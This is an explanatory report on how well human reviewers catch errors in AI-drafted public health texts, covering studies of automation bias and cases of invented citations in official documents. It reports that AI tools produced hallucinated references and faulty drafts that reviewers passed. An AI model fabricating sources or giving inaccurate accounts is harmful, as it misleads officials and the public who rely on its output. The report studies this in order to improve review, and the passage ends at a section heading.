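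| US translation rule | Binding federal regulation | A qualified human translator | The machine translation | Written language access procedures | HHS considers whether the procedures are effective, but sets no measure |
| Kansas ITEC | Binding on state executive agencies | Knowledgeable staff | Accuracy, appropriateness, privacy, neutrality and security | An inventory of significant AI uses | An annual review checks compliance with policy |
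| Woods (Oregon) | Binding on state executive agencies | A qualified person of suitable seniority | Accuracy and legal, regulatory and ethical compliance | Incidents and violations, but not individual reviews | No, although experts must sample batch output |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Same as Article 50(4) | Same as Article 50(4) | A review policy and a responsible person, but not individual reviews | No |
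| CDC | Advice | A person, with expert review | Accuracy, completeness, hallucinations and citations | How staff use AI and with what results | No, although CDC suggests measuring the effects of AI use |
| Kansas Health Institute template | Advice until an organization adopts it | The user for low-risk tasks, the usual quality process for others | Accuracy and bias | Staff use of AI and its known limitations | Regular audits, with no set measure |

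The sources agree fairly well on what a reviewer should check, but none clearly requires a record for each text showing that the check took place.

None of these laws and policies requires an agency to measure its reviewers' catch rate, the share of errors in a draft that they correct before release. Kansas's annual review could confirm that every release had a reviewer without checking whether the reviewers caught any errors. CDC estimates that its internal AI tool saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, but its guide gives no figure for errors that reviewers caught or missed. Saved hours are easier to count, and managers who see only that number will tend to think the tool is working well.

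Oregon's sampling rule comes closest to measuring errors. If a department generates 600 text messages and an expert checks a random 60 without finding an error, nearly 30 of the 600 could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure assumes she notices every error in the messages she reads. If she notices only half, nearly 60 could be wrong.

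## How often do reviewers catch errors, and why do they miss them?

In the experiment closest to public health review, doctors answering patients' messages corrected about a third of the faulty AI drafts. None of the experiments described here involved press officers, editors or epidemiologists, but a doctor checking an AI-drafted reply has much the same job as a health department's reviewer. Both read a plausible text on a subject they know and decide whether it can go out.

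### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 messages of the kind that patients send through an online portal, with an AI-drafted reply to each, and could edit the reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

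- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* measured the catch rate directly by checking whether each physician's edits had removed the error. On average, the physicians missed the error in 66.6% of the faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four faulty drafts, while the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

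Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Together, these figures mean that at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A department that counts edited drafts as carefully reviewed will therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

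The outdated vaccine guidance matters most for public health work. It resembles the Alder County release's statement that babies were too young for the measles vaccine, which was correct until the state changed its advice. Most of the primary care physicians failed to correct the old guidance, even though they regularly advise patients on vaccines. A specialist who checks the draft against the current guidance would probably do better, but one who relies on memory might not.

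After the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. At least four of the 20 must have called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. Reviewers can't count the errors they failed to notice, so their confidence is a poor guide to how many they catch.

The estimate that physicians caught one third of the errors is rough. If the 80 decisions (20 physicians, four errors each) had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 23% to 44%. Because each physician made four of the decisions, they weren't independent, and the real interval is probably wider. The choice of errors matters even more. With only four, replacing one with an error that is easier to catch, such as a dose a hundred times too high, could have raised the average substantially.

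### What doctors change when they edit

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) examined what doctors do with drafts that nobody had selected for their errors. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from the LLM GPT-4o by hand, and a third told the model what to change.

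The doctors who edited by hand changed 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). Those who gave instructions changed 51. Across the two groups, deletions were the most common edit, because the doctors thought patients wanted shorter answers.

The doctors caught some errors. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, which is false, and both doctors who saw that draft took the claim out. Another told patients not to eat for six hours beforehand. That advice suits a general anesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one, and at this hospital two hours is enough. Cataract surgeons use these facts every working day. The researchers didn't count the errors in the drafts that the doctors left alone, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from the study.

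Light editing still produced good answers. Other doctors, who didn't know who or what had written each answer, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer higher than the unaided ones for accuracy, completeness and safety. They rated as harmful 14 of the answers that doctors had written from scratch, 7 of the hand-edited ones and 5 of the ones revised by instruction.

So the final text can be better even with a low catch rate, if the drafts are good and the alternative is a hurried human answer. The unaided answers averaged only about 90 characters. A health department doesn't normally write one-line advisories, so it has less to gain from AI drafts.

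Clinicians seem more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots they used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Some of this is probably caution, but much of the editing may have been trimming, because the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. The pilots commonly measured the amount of editing and message length. These measures can't show how many errors reached patients, since some of Biro's physicians edited drafts and left the errors in.

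### Deferring to the machine

The usual explanation for these misses is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and check it less than one's own work or a colleague's. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two forms of this bias: following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and failing to act because the system didn't prompt one to.

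Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen themselves but attributed to a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table uses figures from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) to show the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

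| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The fall is very large, though part of the gap arises because correct suggestions help readers. Sánchez also warns against applying the numbers to real screening, because no patient's care depended on the readings and real systems are wrong far less often. The experiment still shows that bad advice can sway experienced people when the answer is uncertain.

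*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more recent trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes during the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

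The physicians with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 20. The physicians with the altered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

If these averages cover all six cases, the damage in the three altered cases was about twice the average, because nothing was wrong with the other three. On that assumption, physicians still reached the right diagnosis in between half and two-thirds of the altered cases. This looks better than the one third in Biro's study, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. The physicians may have done better because they had more than 12 minutes per case and had to produce their own answer. Some of them also never looked at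 the bad advice.

The 20-hour course did not make the physicians in this trial immune to bad AI advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that training is useless. It also compared bad advice only with good advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. In that study, correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

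Some of this deference is not specific to AI. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. A wrong figure from a respected colleague would probably get through a department's clearance about as easily as one from AI. A director who blames every missed error on AI will overlook the errors her staff have always missed.

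People can also trust AI too little. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why access helped so little, but one suggestion is that the physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses what an AI draft says can likewise change a correct sentence into a wrong one.

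Expertise helps reviewers catch errors. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Training had a far stronger effect in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast imaging cases, where the odds ratio for automation bias was 0.09. If 60% of the junior doctors showed automation bias, that ratio would mean only about 12% of the senior ones did. The sample was small, and Dratsch's figures give an odds ratio of about 0.3, so the true effect is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues also report that people defer more when an output is harder to check. These findings support giving the draft to someone who knows the subject and attaching the sources, so that the reviewer can check a figure in seconds.

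### The draft as a starting point

Anchoring means that a person's judgment shifts toward the first version she sees. An epidemiologist editing a draft heat advisory decides whether its recommendation is bad enough to change, which is a much lower standard than she would apply if she were writing the advisory and deciding what to recommend.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, an eye surgeon described a draft that told patients they could wash their hair one week after surgery. He would have told them to wait two weeks, but he left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong". Another doctor worried that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

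The length of the answers is better evidence than these remarks. Doctors who wrote from scratch used about 90 characters, while those who edited a draft by hand used about 335, even though they said that patients prefer short answers. The draft clearly had a large influence on what they sent. They may have kept some of the extra text to save effort, or sensibly kept useful detail that they wouldn't have bothered to type.

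Anchoring is a bigger problem for a health department than for a single doctor, because the department's advice has to be consistent. Suppose a county's website tells residents to run their taps for five minutes after a boil-water notice ends, and a draft says two. A reviewer may think two minutes is reasonable and approve it. Residents will then see conflicting instructions from the department, and some will follow the shorter one. The reviewer would catch the difference by comparing the draft with the county's own guidance, but not by asking whether two minutes sounds acceptable.

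### Does fluent text seem more true?

Fluent writing probably makes reviewers more likely to miss errors, but the evidence is indirect. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge a text true if it is easy to process. LLM drafts are easy to read even when they are wrong, so reviewers are probably affected to some degree. The eye surgeons called their drafts "well-written", "complete" and "accurate", although they also complained about the length and the textbook tone.

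No one seems to have isolated the effect of fluent prose on reviewers of AI text. Sánchez searched the clinical literature up to August 2026 and found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse, but calls it plausible. Biro used only AI drafts, so the study has no clumsy human drafts for comparison. A simple experiment would give reviewers the same false statements in polished and in awkward prose and count how many they catch in each.

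If the effect is real, public health texts are especially vulnerable to it because agencies work hard to make them easy to read. An editor who turns a dense paragraph about disinfecting a flooded well with bleach into two short sentences helps households follow it, but may also make the next reviewer less likely to question a wrong dose. Agencies should still use plain language, but this risk is a reason to check the figures both before and after the final edit.

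### When most drafts are fine

Reviewers pay less attention when there are few errors to find. Most of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study were sound, and the researchers wrote that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", Medical Economics reports. Naito also cites evidence that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them.

This can't be the main reason people missed errors in the experiments, because errors were common there. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, as were 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment and half of the recommendations given to the group that received altered LLM advice.

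If one draft in 50 has a serious error and a specialist reads 10 a week, she will see such an error about once every five weeks. After a month of sound drafts, it is natural to skim the next one, and most of the time skimming does no harm. So reviewers in a real department could catch a smaller share of errors than the one third that Biro and colleagues measured.

Tiredness may make this worse. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, mentions long shifts and reduced vigilance as possible reasons why physicians accept AI recommendations uncritically. Both explanations are very reasonable, but the trial didn't test them because it didn't vary either factor.

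Reviewers might also lose some of their skill if they stop writing. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy. In four Polish centers, 19 experienced doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because seasonal changes or a different mix of patients might explain the fall. Looking for growths is also very different from reading press releases. Still, a department could protect itself with little effort by having its specialists write an advisory from scratch now and then.

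### What the draft leaves out

A wrong number is at least on the page. To notice a missing warning, the reviewer has to think of it herself, and the draft gives her no reason to. Only five of Biro's 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis case, where the reply contained generic advice about stomach viruses and nothing about the emergency. (With at least 13 misses on each of the other drafts, 15 misses here would bring the average to 67.5% or more, slightly above the reported 66.6%, so one of the published figures is probably a little off.)

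The physicians missed errors printed in the text nearly as often as they missed omissions. The difference between 13 and 15 physicians out of 20 could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that omissions are harder to catch, though other evidence makes that likely.

When the doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study edited drafts by hand, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but added new content in only 14 cases. The drafts were long, so perhaps they needed few additions. But the doctors also described thinking differently when they edited than when they wrote from scratch. One said that when she wrote from scratch, she kept asking herself, "Am I forgetting something?" Doctors who edited talked about scanning long drafts and deciding what to add or delete. Reviewers can prompt themselves to ask what is missing by listing the necessary content before they open the draft.

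An eye-tracking experiment on mammograms, also in Sánchez's review, shows that readers can miss cancers because an AI failed to mark them. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The same readers examined the cases both ways, so the difficulty of seeing the cancers can't explain the drop. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the drop in practice is unknown.

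A list in a draft can likewise lead reviewers to assume that nothing is missing, though the comparison isn't exact because a screening tool is meant to mark every danger and a draft isn't. In the Alder County release, a reviewer might have checked the three higher-risk groups on the list without checking whether pregnant women had been left out.

### From a patient's inbox to a public notice

A health department has some advantages over Biro's physicians in catching errors. A press release has identifiable sources that its reviewer can open. Several people usually see the text before it goes out, while a doctor answers a patient alone. If three readers each caught a third of the errors independently, together they would catch about 70%.

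The three reviewers' checks are probably not independent. All three may trust the same outdated page, and the second and third readers will probably also miss the errors that most people miss. The protocol for the Pakistani trial also lists diffusion of responsibility, in which each person checks less because others share the job, as a possible cause of automation bias. If each approver is as good as Biro's physicians, a chain of three therefore catches between a third and 70% of errors, and the lower half of that range seems more likely when none of them knows who is checking the facts.

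Simulated work could bias the results either way. A doctor who knows that no patient will read the message may take less care, or she may take more because researchers will examine her answers and she has no patients waiting. Evidence from real work suggests that time pressure is a serious problem. Naito cites research on patent offices which found that after promotions cut the time examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. Peer reviewers miss errors too. He cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two likely fabricated references, despite passing peer review.

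Newer models make fewer errors, but this weakens the evidence only somewhat, because the experiments measured how people respond to errors that are already there, and that depends mostly on the people. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians who saw warning cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, so the second group still had room to improve. Better models could even lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the remaining errors are subtler and reviewers have more reason to trust the draft.

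A reasonable working assumption is that a knowledgeable person who reads a draft quickly, without the sources open, will catch one third of the errors. A specialist who matches every claim to a source passage should catch many more of the false statements, but none of these studies measured how many. A department would need to test its own reviewers before assuming that they catch 90%.

### How many errors get published?

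The catch rate is only one of three numbers that determine how many errors reach the public. The others are the number of drafts, N, and the probability that a draft contains a serious error, p. If c is the catch rate, the expected number of texts published with an error is

N × p × (1 − c)

Naito uses the same formula with different letters. N × p is the number of faulty drafts, and 1 − c is the share of them that the reviewer misses.

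Suppose a department drafts 600 texts a year with AI and 5% of them, or 30, contain a serious error. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the rate for public health texts. At the catch rate from Biro's study, reviewers would correct 10 of the faulty drafts and the department would publish the other 20.

The next table varies both numbers. Only the catch rate of one third comes from a measurement.

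| Share of drafts with a serious error (assumed) | No review | One third caught | Two thirds caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 published | 8 | 4 | about 1 |
| 5% | 30 published | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 60 published | 40 | 20 | 6 |

The right value for p depends heavily on what counts as a serious error. More than a quarter of the model's consent texts in the Beijing study contained a hallucination, but many of those might have harmed nobody. A value of 2% may be too high for a routine post about clinic hours, while 10% may be too low for an outbreak notice based on guidance that changed yesterday, unless the press officer gives the model the new guidance.

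By the same formula, complacency matters most when reviewers catch most of the errors. If a new model makes half as many errors and the department produces the same number of texts, reviewers who used to catch a third of the errors could stop catching any and the department would still publish fewer than before. But if reviewers who used to catch 90% relax because the model is better and catch only 70%, the share that gets through triples from 10% to 30%, and the department publishes 50% more errors than before.

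The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, such as when an editor cuts a correct exception to save space. It also treats all serious errors alike. A wrong bleach dose is much worse than wrong opening hours, so a department should separately estimate how many faulty texts it publishes a year among those where an error would do the most harm.

A manager sees only the errors that reviewers catch, which number N × p × c. In the first example, she sees 10 corrections a year and has no record of the 20 published errors, except any that readers report. If corrections fall to five the next year, she may conclude that the drafts have improved, but the reviewers could instead have become half as good at catching errors. The department would publish 10 errors if only p had halved, and 25 if only c had halved.

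## How did false citations get into official health documents?

Outsiders sometimes find errors that a manager can't see because her reviewers missed them. In 2025 and 2026, reporters and opposing lawyers found references to studies that apparently don't exist in a US report on children's health, a Canadian province's plan for staffing its health system, and federal grant notices on teen pregnancy. False citations have also turned up outside health, for example in South Africa's draft AI policy. In the health cases, the problems with the references are fairly clear, but much less is public about who reviewed the documents, so explaining why review failed involves some guesswork.

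### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released its report on childhood chronic disease on May 22, 2025. Kennedy said the report drew on "gold-standard" science. It had 73 pages and 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

A week later, the nonprofit news outlet NOTUS published *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, which found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. Dozens of other references had broken links, missing or incorrect authors, or wrong issue numbers. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, said that neither she nor her colleagues had written the study of adolescents that the report credited to her. The journal issue named in the reference contained no study with that title. Harold Farber,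 a children's lung specialist, denied writing a paper that the report cited for its claim that 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed. When NOTUS searched Google for the paper's exact title, the only result was the MAHA report.

The false references resembled the named researchers' real work. Keyes studies mental health and substance use, and Farber has published similar research on asthma. But Farber said even his real study would not have supported the claim, because its data came from a single Medicaid managed care program in Texas between 2011 and 2015.

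The report also cited real studies for claims they did not support. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, although one of the review's statisticians said it had not included psychotherapy. It cited a study of college students for a statement about children's sleep. Software that only checks whether a cited work exists would not have caught the error about the review, but it might have flagged the sleep study because the reference named the wrong journal.

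The White House press secretary and an HHS spokesperson dismissed the problems as formatting issues. HHS said it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that the report's substance had not changed. The administration removed the seven references, but NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version.

Formatting errors can explain a broken link or a wrong issue number, but not a study that its supposed author never wrote. If the errors had only been in formatting, the intended papers would exist and the commission could have corrected the references. Removing a reference also leaves the claim it supported with less evidence, so the commission needed to find another source for each claim or cut it.

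### A staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

In March 2023, Newfoundland and Labrador hired the consulting firm Deloitte to write a plan for recruiting and keeping health workers. *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, 2023) valued the contract at $1.1 million, but the province paid nearly $1.6 million. Its health department published the 526-page plan in May 2025. According to CTV News, the plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring.

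Six months later, a local news outlet reported at least four false citations in it. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* describes three of them in detail:

- One supported the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training replacements. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author of the cited study, said that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.
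- Another supported the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, also a supposed co-author, said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named in the citation.
- The third supported the uncontroversial claim that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress. Its link led to an article on another subject.

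An automated link checker would probably have passed the third citation, because the link worked. A person who clicked the link and read the title would have noticed the problem in a few seconds.

The fourth citation concerned virtual care. The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations* reports that the health department first told Deloitte, which had made the errors, to confirm the accuracy of its own citations and literature review, and that Deloitte acknowledged all four citations were wrong.

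A few days after the first story, an unnamed Deloitte spokesperson said in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* that AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The firm accepted full responsibility for the citations' accuracy and promised to correct them. The premier's office asked for a review of what guidelines could prevent a repeat. Deloitte did not answer questions about a refund, although its Australian firm had recently agreed to give that country's government a partial refund for a report with similar errors.

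If "support" means that consultants wrote a claim and then asked AI for a study to back it, that use of the tool makes fabricated citations likely. An LLM produces likely text, and the most likely response to a request for a paper showing that local recruitment saves money is a reference with roughly that title. The paper that Tomblin Murphy disowned was called "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada". Real studies rarely match a claim so closely, so a reviewer should be a little suspicious when a citation does.

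Deloitte also said that the corrections would not affect the plan's findings. That may be true of the finding about respiratory therapists, since few people doubt that the pandemic was stressful. It is harder to accept for the claims about cost, because Fortune (2025) reports that the plan used made-up papers to draw conclusions for cost-effectiveness analyses. Those conclusions could still be right, but Deloitte would need to produce other evidence for them.

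### Grant notices on teen pregnancy

The US Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program gives grants to local governments and nonprofits, and Congress provided $101 million for it in 2026. On June 23, 2026, HHS published two notices inviting applications under new rules. One rule required grantees to promote "body literacy", which the notices define as understanding how a healthy body functions.

Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education organization sued in July. Their opening brief, Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026), objects to a claim in the notices that girls who receive body literacy education are "much more likely to remain abstinent" than those who don't. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, reported in a declaration that five of the seven articles cited in the notices were not where the citations placed them. Two seemed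 to be completely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals, but the plaintiffs said those articles didn't support the claim.

A lawyer for one side has strong reason to look for errors, but anyone can check whether a cited article exists. HHS seems not to have disputed the list. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) states that the department offered "no defense" of the sources. According to the plaintiffs, HHS argued that emergency proceedings made a full discussion of the merits impossible and that a later review would show that it had acted reasonably.

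An attentive reader could have suspected a problem in one HHS notice without looking anything up. On page 5, HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of body literacy education standards nationwide. On page 6, it stated that girls who had received such education behaved differently from those who hadn't. Researchers could have studied a few local programs without national standards, but the contrast should have prompted a reviewer to check the footnotes.

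On August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He declined to restore grants HHS had already canceled and warned that conclusions reached so early in a case were tentative.

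By then the application deadline had passed. King County, one of the plaintiffs, had applied on July 18 with a new abstinence-only program to try to meet the notice's terms. A false citation in a grant notice can do harm before anyone corrects it, because applicants have to design their programs around the agency's claims.

### Did AI write the citations?

Only Deloitte has admitted using AI, and it did not explicitly say that AI had invented the four false references. The evidence in the other two cases is more indirect.

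| Case | Evidence of AI use | Likely but unproven | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | References to studies that don't exist, and reported traces of ChatGPT in some links | Somebody used a chatbot to find references | Early drafts or chat logs |
| Newfoundland and Labrador plan | Deloitte's statement that it used AI for a few citations | AI invented the four false ones | Deloitte's working files |
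| Teen pregnancy grant notices | The pattern of errors in the references | AI supplied the faulty references | The record of what HHS staff consulted |

KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* notes that the White House had not confirmed using AI. PolitiFact lists a Washington Post story on whether AI had garbled the report's science. Critics have also pointed to apparent traces of ChatGPT in some of the report's web links. If the traces are genuine, they are better evidence of AI use than a cited study that can't be found, because a person compiling references by hand would have no reason to type them. They would show that somebody used ChatGPT to collect those references, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report.

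In the grant case, Cooper's remark about a hallmark means that the errors look like those AI makes. To find that AI wrote the citations, Cooper would need evidence of how HHS produced them, and Cooper did not yet have the full administrative record, the file of material behind the department's decision.

The pattern is still good evidence that AI was involved. People who copy references by hand get years and journals wrong, but they rarely invent an entire article by accident. Suppose a reader initially saw a 30% chance that AI had supplied the references, and that errors like these are 20 times as common in AI-generated references as in human ones. She should now be about 90% sure that AI was involved. Both starting numbers are guesses, but only a reader who was very skeptical at first would still think AI unlikely.

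Even if AI invented the citations, HHS staff may not have used it themselves. They could have copied the references from a memo by an outside group whose author had used a chatbot. A rule against staff using AI would not have kept those references out, but staff would have caught them by searching for each title.

Some coverage of the ruling went further than the judge. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, treats AI use as established. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) directs HHS to stop implementing the policy and doesn't mention AI. HealthDay (2026) opens its story with the missing studies, as though the decision depended on them, but they were a small part of it. Cooper also thought that the policy's key terms were probably too vague to follow, and that HHS had not justified requiring every grantee to teach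 abstinence.

Whether AI was responsible matters a great deal to HHS's reputation but less to a reviewer, who can catch an invented article by looking for it in the journal, whether a model or a careless employee made it up.

### Three ways that review fails

A false citation can reach the public because nobody reviewed the text, because the reviewers did not open the sources, or because each approver assumed that someone else had checked. The published error is the same in each case, so readers cannot tell from the document which failure occurred.

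**Nobody reviewed the text.** This is the simplest explanation and the hardest to prove without access to an agency's files. It probably applies to the New Brunswick politician who read a chatbot's leftover remarks aloud, because anyone who had read the speech beforehand would have cut them. It is less likely for the health documents, because it would be surprising if nobody had read a flagship report from a commission led by the health secretary, or a plan that cost $1.6 million. But reviewers can read a document's main text carefully and never check the references in its footnotes.

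The best guess for all three health cases is that the reviewers did not open the sources. The false references were formatted correctly and the sentences they supported sounded reasonable, so a reader who didn't look them up had little reason to doubt them. Automation bias may have made this worse if the reviewers knew that a usually reliable tool had supplied the references, but people were already skipping footnotes long before AI.

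Checking every citation in the MAHA report would have been tedious but feasible. Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies* says NOTUS reporters spent five days going through the 522 citations, or about 104 a day. That is little work for a document meant to guide national policy.

A spot check of the MAHA report would have been less reliable at finding the seven missing studies. A reviewer who looked up 20 of the 522 references at random would have had about a 24% chance of picking at least one of them. If the "dozens" of ordinary errors means at least 24 more faulty references, her chance of finding something wrong rises to about 70%. A couple of dead links in a sample of 20 should prompt her to check the rest.

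Catching the misread studies would have required reading them, not just opening them. Someone had to read at least the methods of one review to discover that it had not included psychotherapy. Reporters found this out partly by writing to the researchers, and an agency can do the same before publication.

**Each approver assumed that someone else had checked.** The clearest example comes from Spokane, Washington, where police sent a fake photograph to the press. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated images fool Spokane city officials twice in six days* reconstructs how this happened.

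On July 1, the department announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly killed a small dog. The dog turned out to be injured but alive, and the department released a photograph of a smiling officer holding a dachshund with its leg in a cast. Detectives had made the picture with AI as a joke. When a communications official asked for photographs of the incident, a supervisor who thought the picture was real passed it on, and the official sent it out. The newspaper printed a cropped version because the picture showed a real undercover officer.

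The picture contained plenty of clues. The garage behind the officer held boxes of "ZEDO SUGAR" and "BEASY" energy drinks, and his sidearm looked like a flintlock pistol. The dog already had a cast on its leg at the supposed scene of its rescue. According to the newspaper, people missed these clues because each person trusted the one before.

A communications official has good reason to trust a photograph from a police supervisor, and a newspaper has good reason to trust one from the police. But each handover in this chain made the picture seem more reliable, although nobody had learned anything new about it. A fourth approver who trusted the third would not have helped. Only the detectives knew where the picture came from, and asking who took it would probably have led back to them.

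The other Spokane case happened within a week. A parks department employee used AI to make a flyer for a ceremony celebrating a clock tower's restored chime, and the mayor's office distributed it. The flyer closely copied a sticker by an artist who used to live in Spokane. City policy requires a disclosure on AI-generated material, but the employee had left it out, so the mayor's office had no warning to check the image more closely.

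Something similar could have happened in Newfoundland and Labrador. The health department may have assumed that a large consulting firm had checked its own references, while the consultants assumed that the tool had found real ones. The department's decision to send the plan back to Deloitte for checking fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because any client would ask a contractor to fix its own mistakes.

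Health departments face the same risk with ordinary text. For example, an epidemiologist might email the press office a paragraph on heat deaths without saying that a chatbot drafted it. The press officer assumes the figures are sound because they came from an epidemiologist, and the director assumes the press officer checked them with an epidemiologist. None of the three has compared the figures with the death records.

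### The errors that never make the news

The known cases of false citations all come from documents where review failed, because newspapers don't report the fabricated citations that reviewers delete before publication. These cases can't show how often review succeeds. They also leave out published errors that nobody has noticed.

The number of faulty documents that make the news depends on how many faulty drafts there are, what share of them reviewers miss, and what share of the published errors outsiders find. Suppose agencies produce 300 drafts with false citations, reviewers stop 90% of them, and outsiders find a tenth of the 30 that get published. That leads to three news stories. There would also be three if agencies produced only 30 such drafts, nobody reviewed them, and outsiders again found a tenth. So the number of scandals alone doesn't show whether human review works.

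Databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem when their entries come from the press. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Newfoundland and Labrador plan reproduces The Independent's story. The database's total depends partly on how much reporters investigate. It could rise because newsrooms started checking footnotes, even if agencies were making fewer mistakes.

The documents in the known cases were also more likely than most to be checked. The MAHA report and the grant notices were politically controversial, and investigative reporters and lawyers preparing a lawsuit examined them. The provincial plan was expensive, and a local scandal over false citations in an education report had broken two months earlier. Even so, the plan's errors stayed online for half a year. Few people would check a county's leaflet on heat stroke as closely.

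False citations are probably overrepresented among the errors that become public because they are easier to prove. A reporter can search for a title and phone the supposed author, who will usually say whether she wrote the paper. Proving that a leaflet omits a necessary warning takes medical knowledge, and the agency can argue that it left the warning out to save space.

The evidence applies well to fact sheets, policy reports and training manuals, which often have references. It applies less directly to press releases and social media posts, where the equivalent error is a wrong figure with no source. The lack of scandals over such posts is weak evidence that they are accurate, because an outsider has a much harder time showing that a figure was made up when there is no footnote to check.

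## Which review arrangements work better, and what do they cost in time?

A reviewer who opened the cited sources could have found most of the false citations in the MAHA report before it came out. But this takes time, and agencies draft with AI mainly to save time. The time a department can spend on checking therefore depends on how much time the drafts actually save.

### How much time do AI drafts save?

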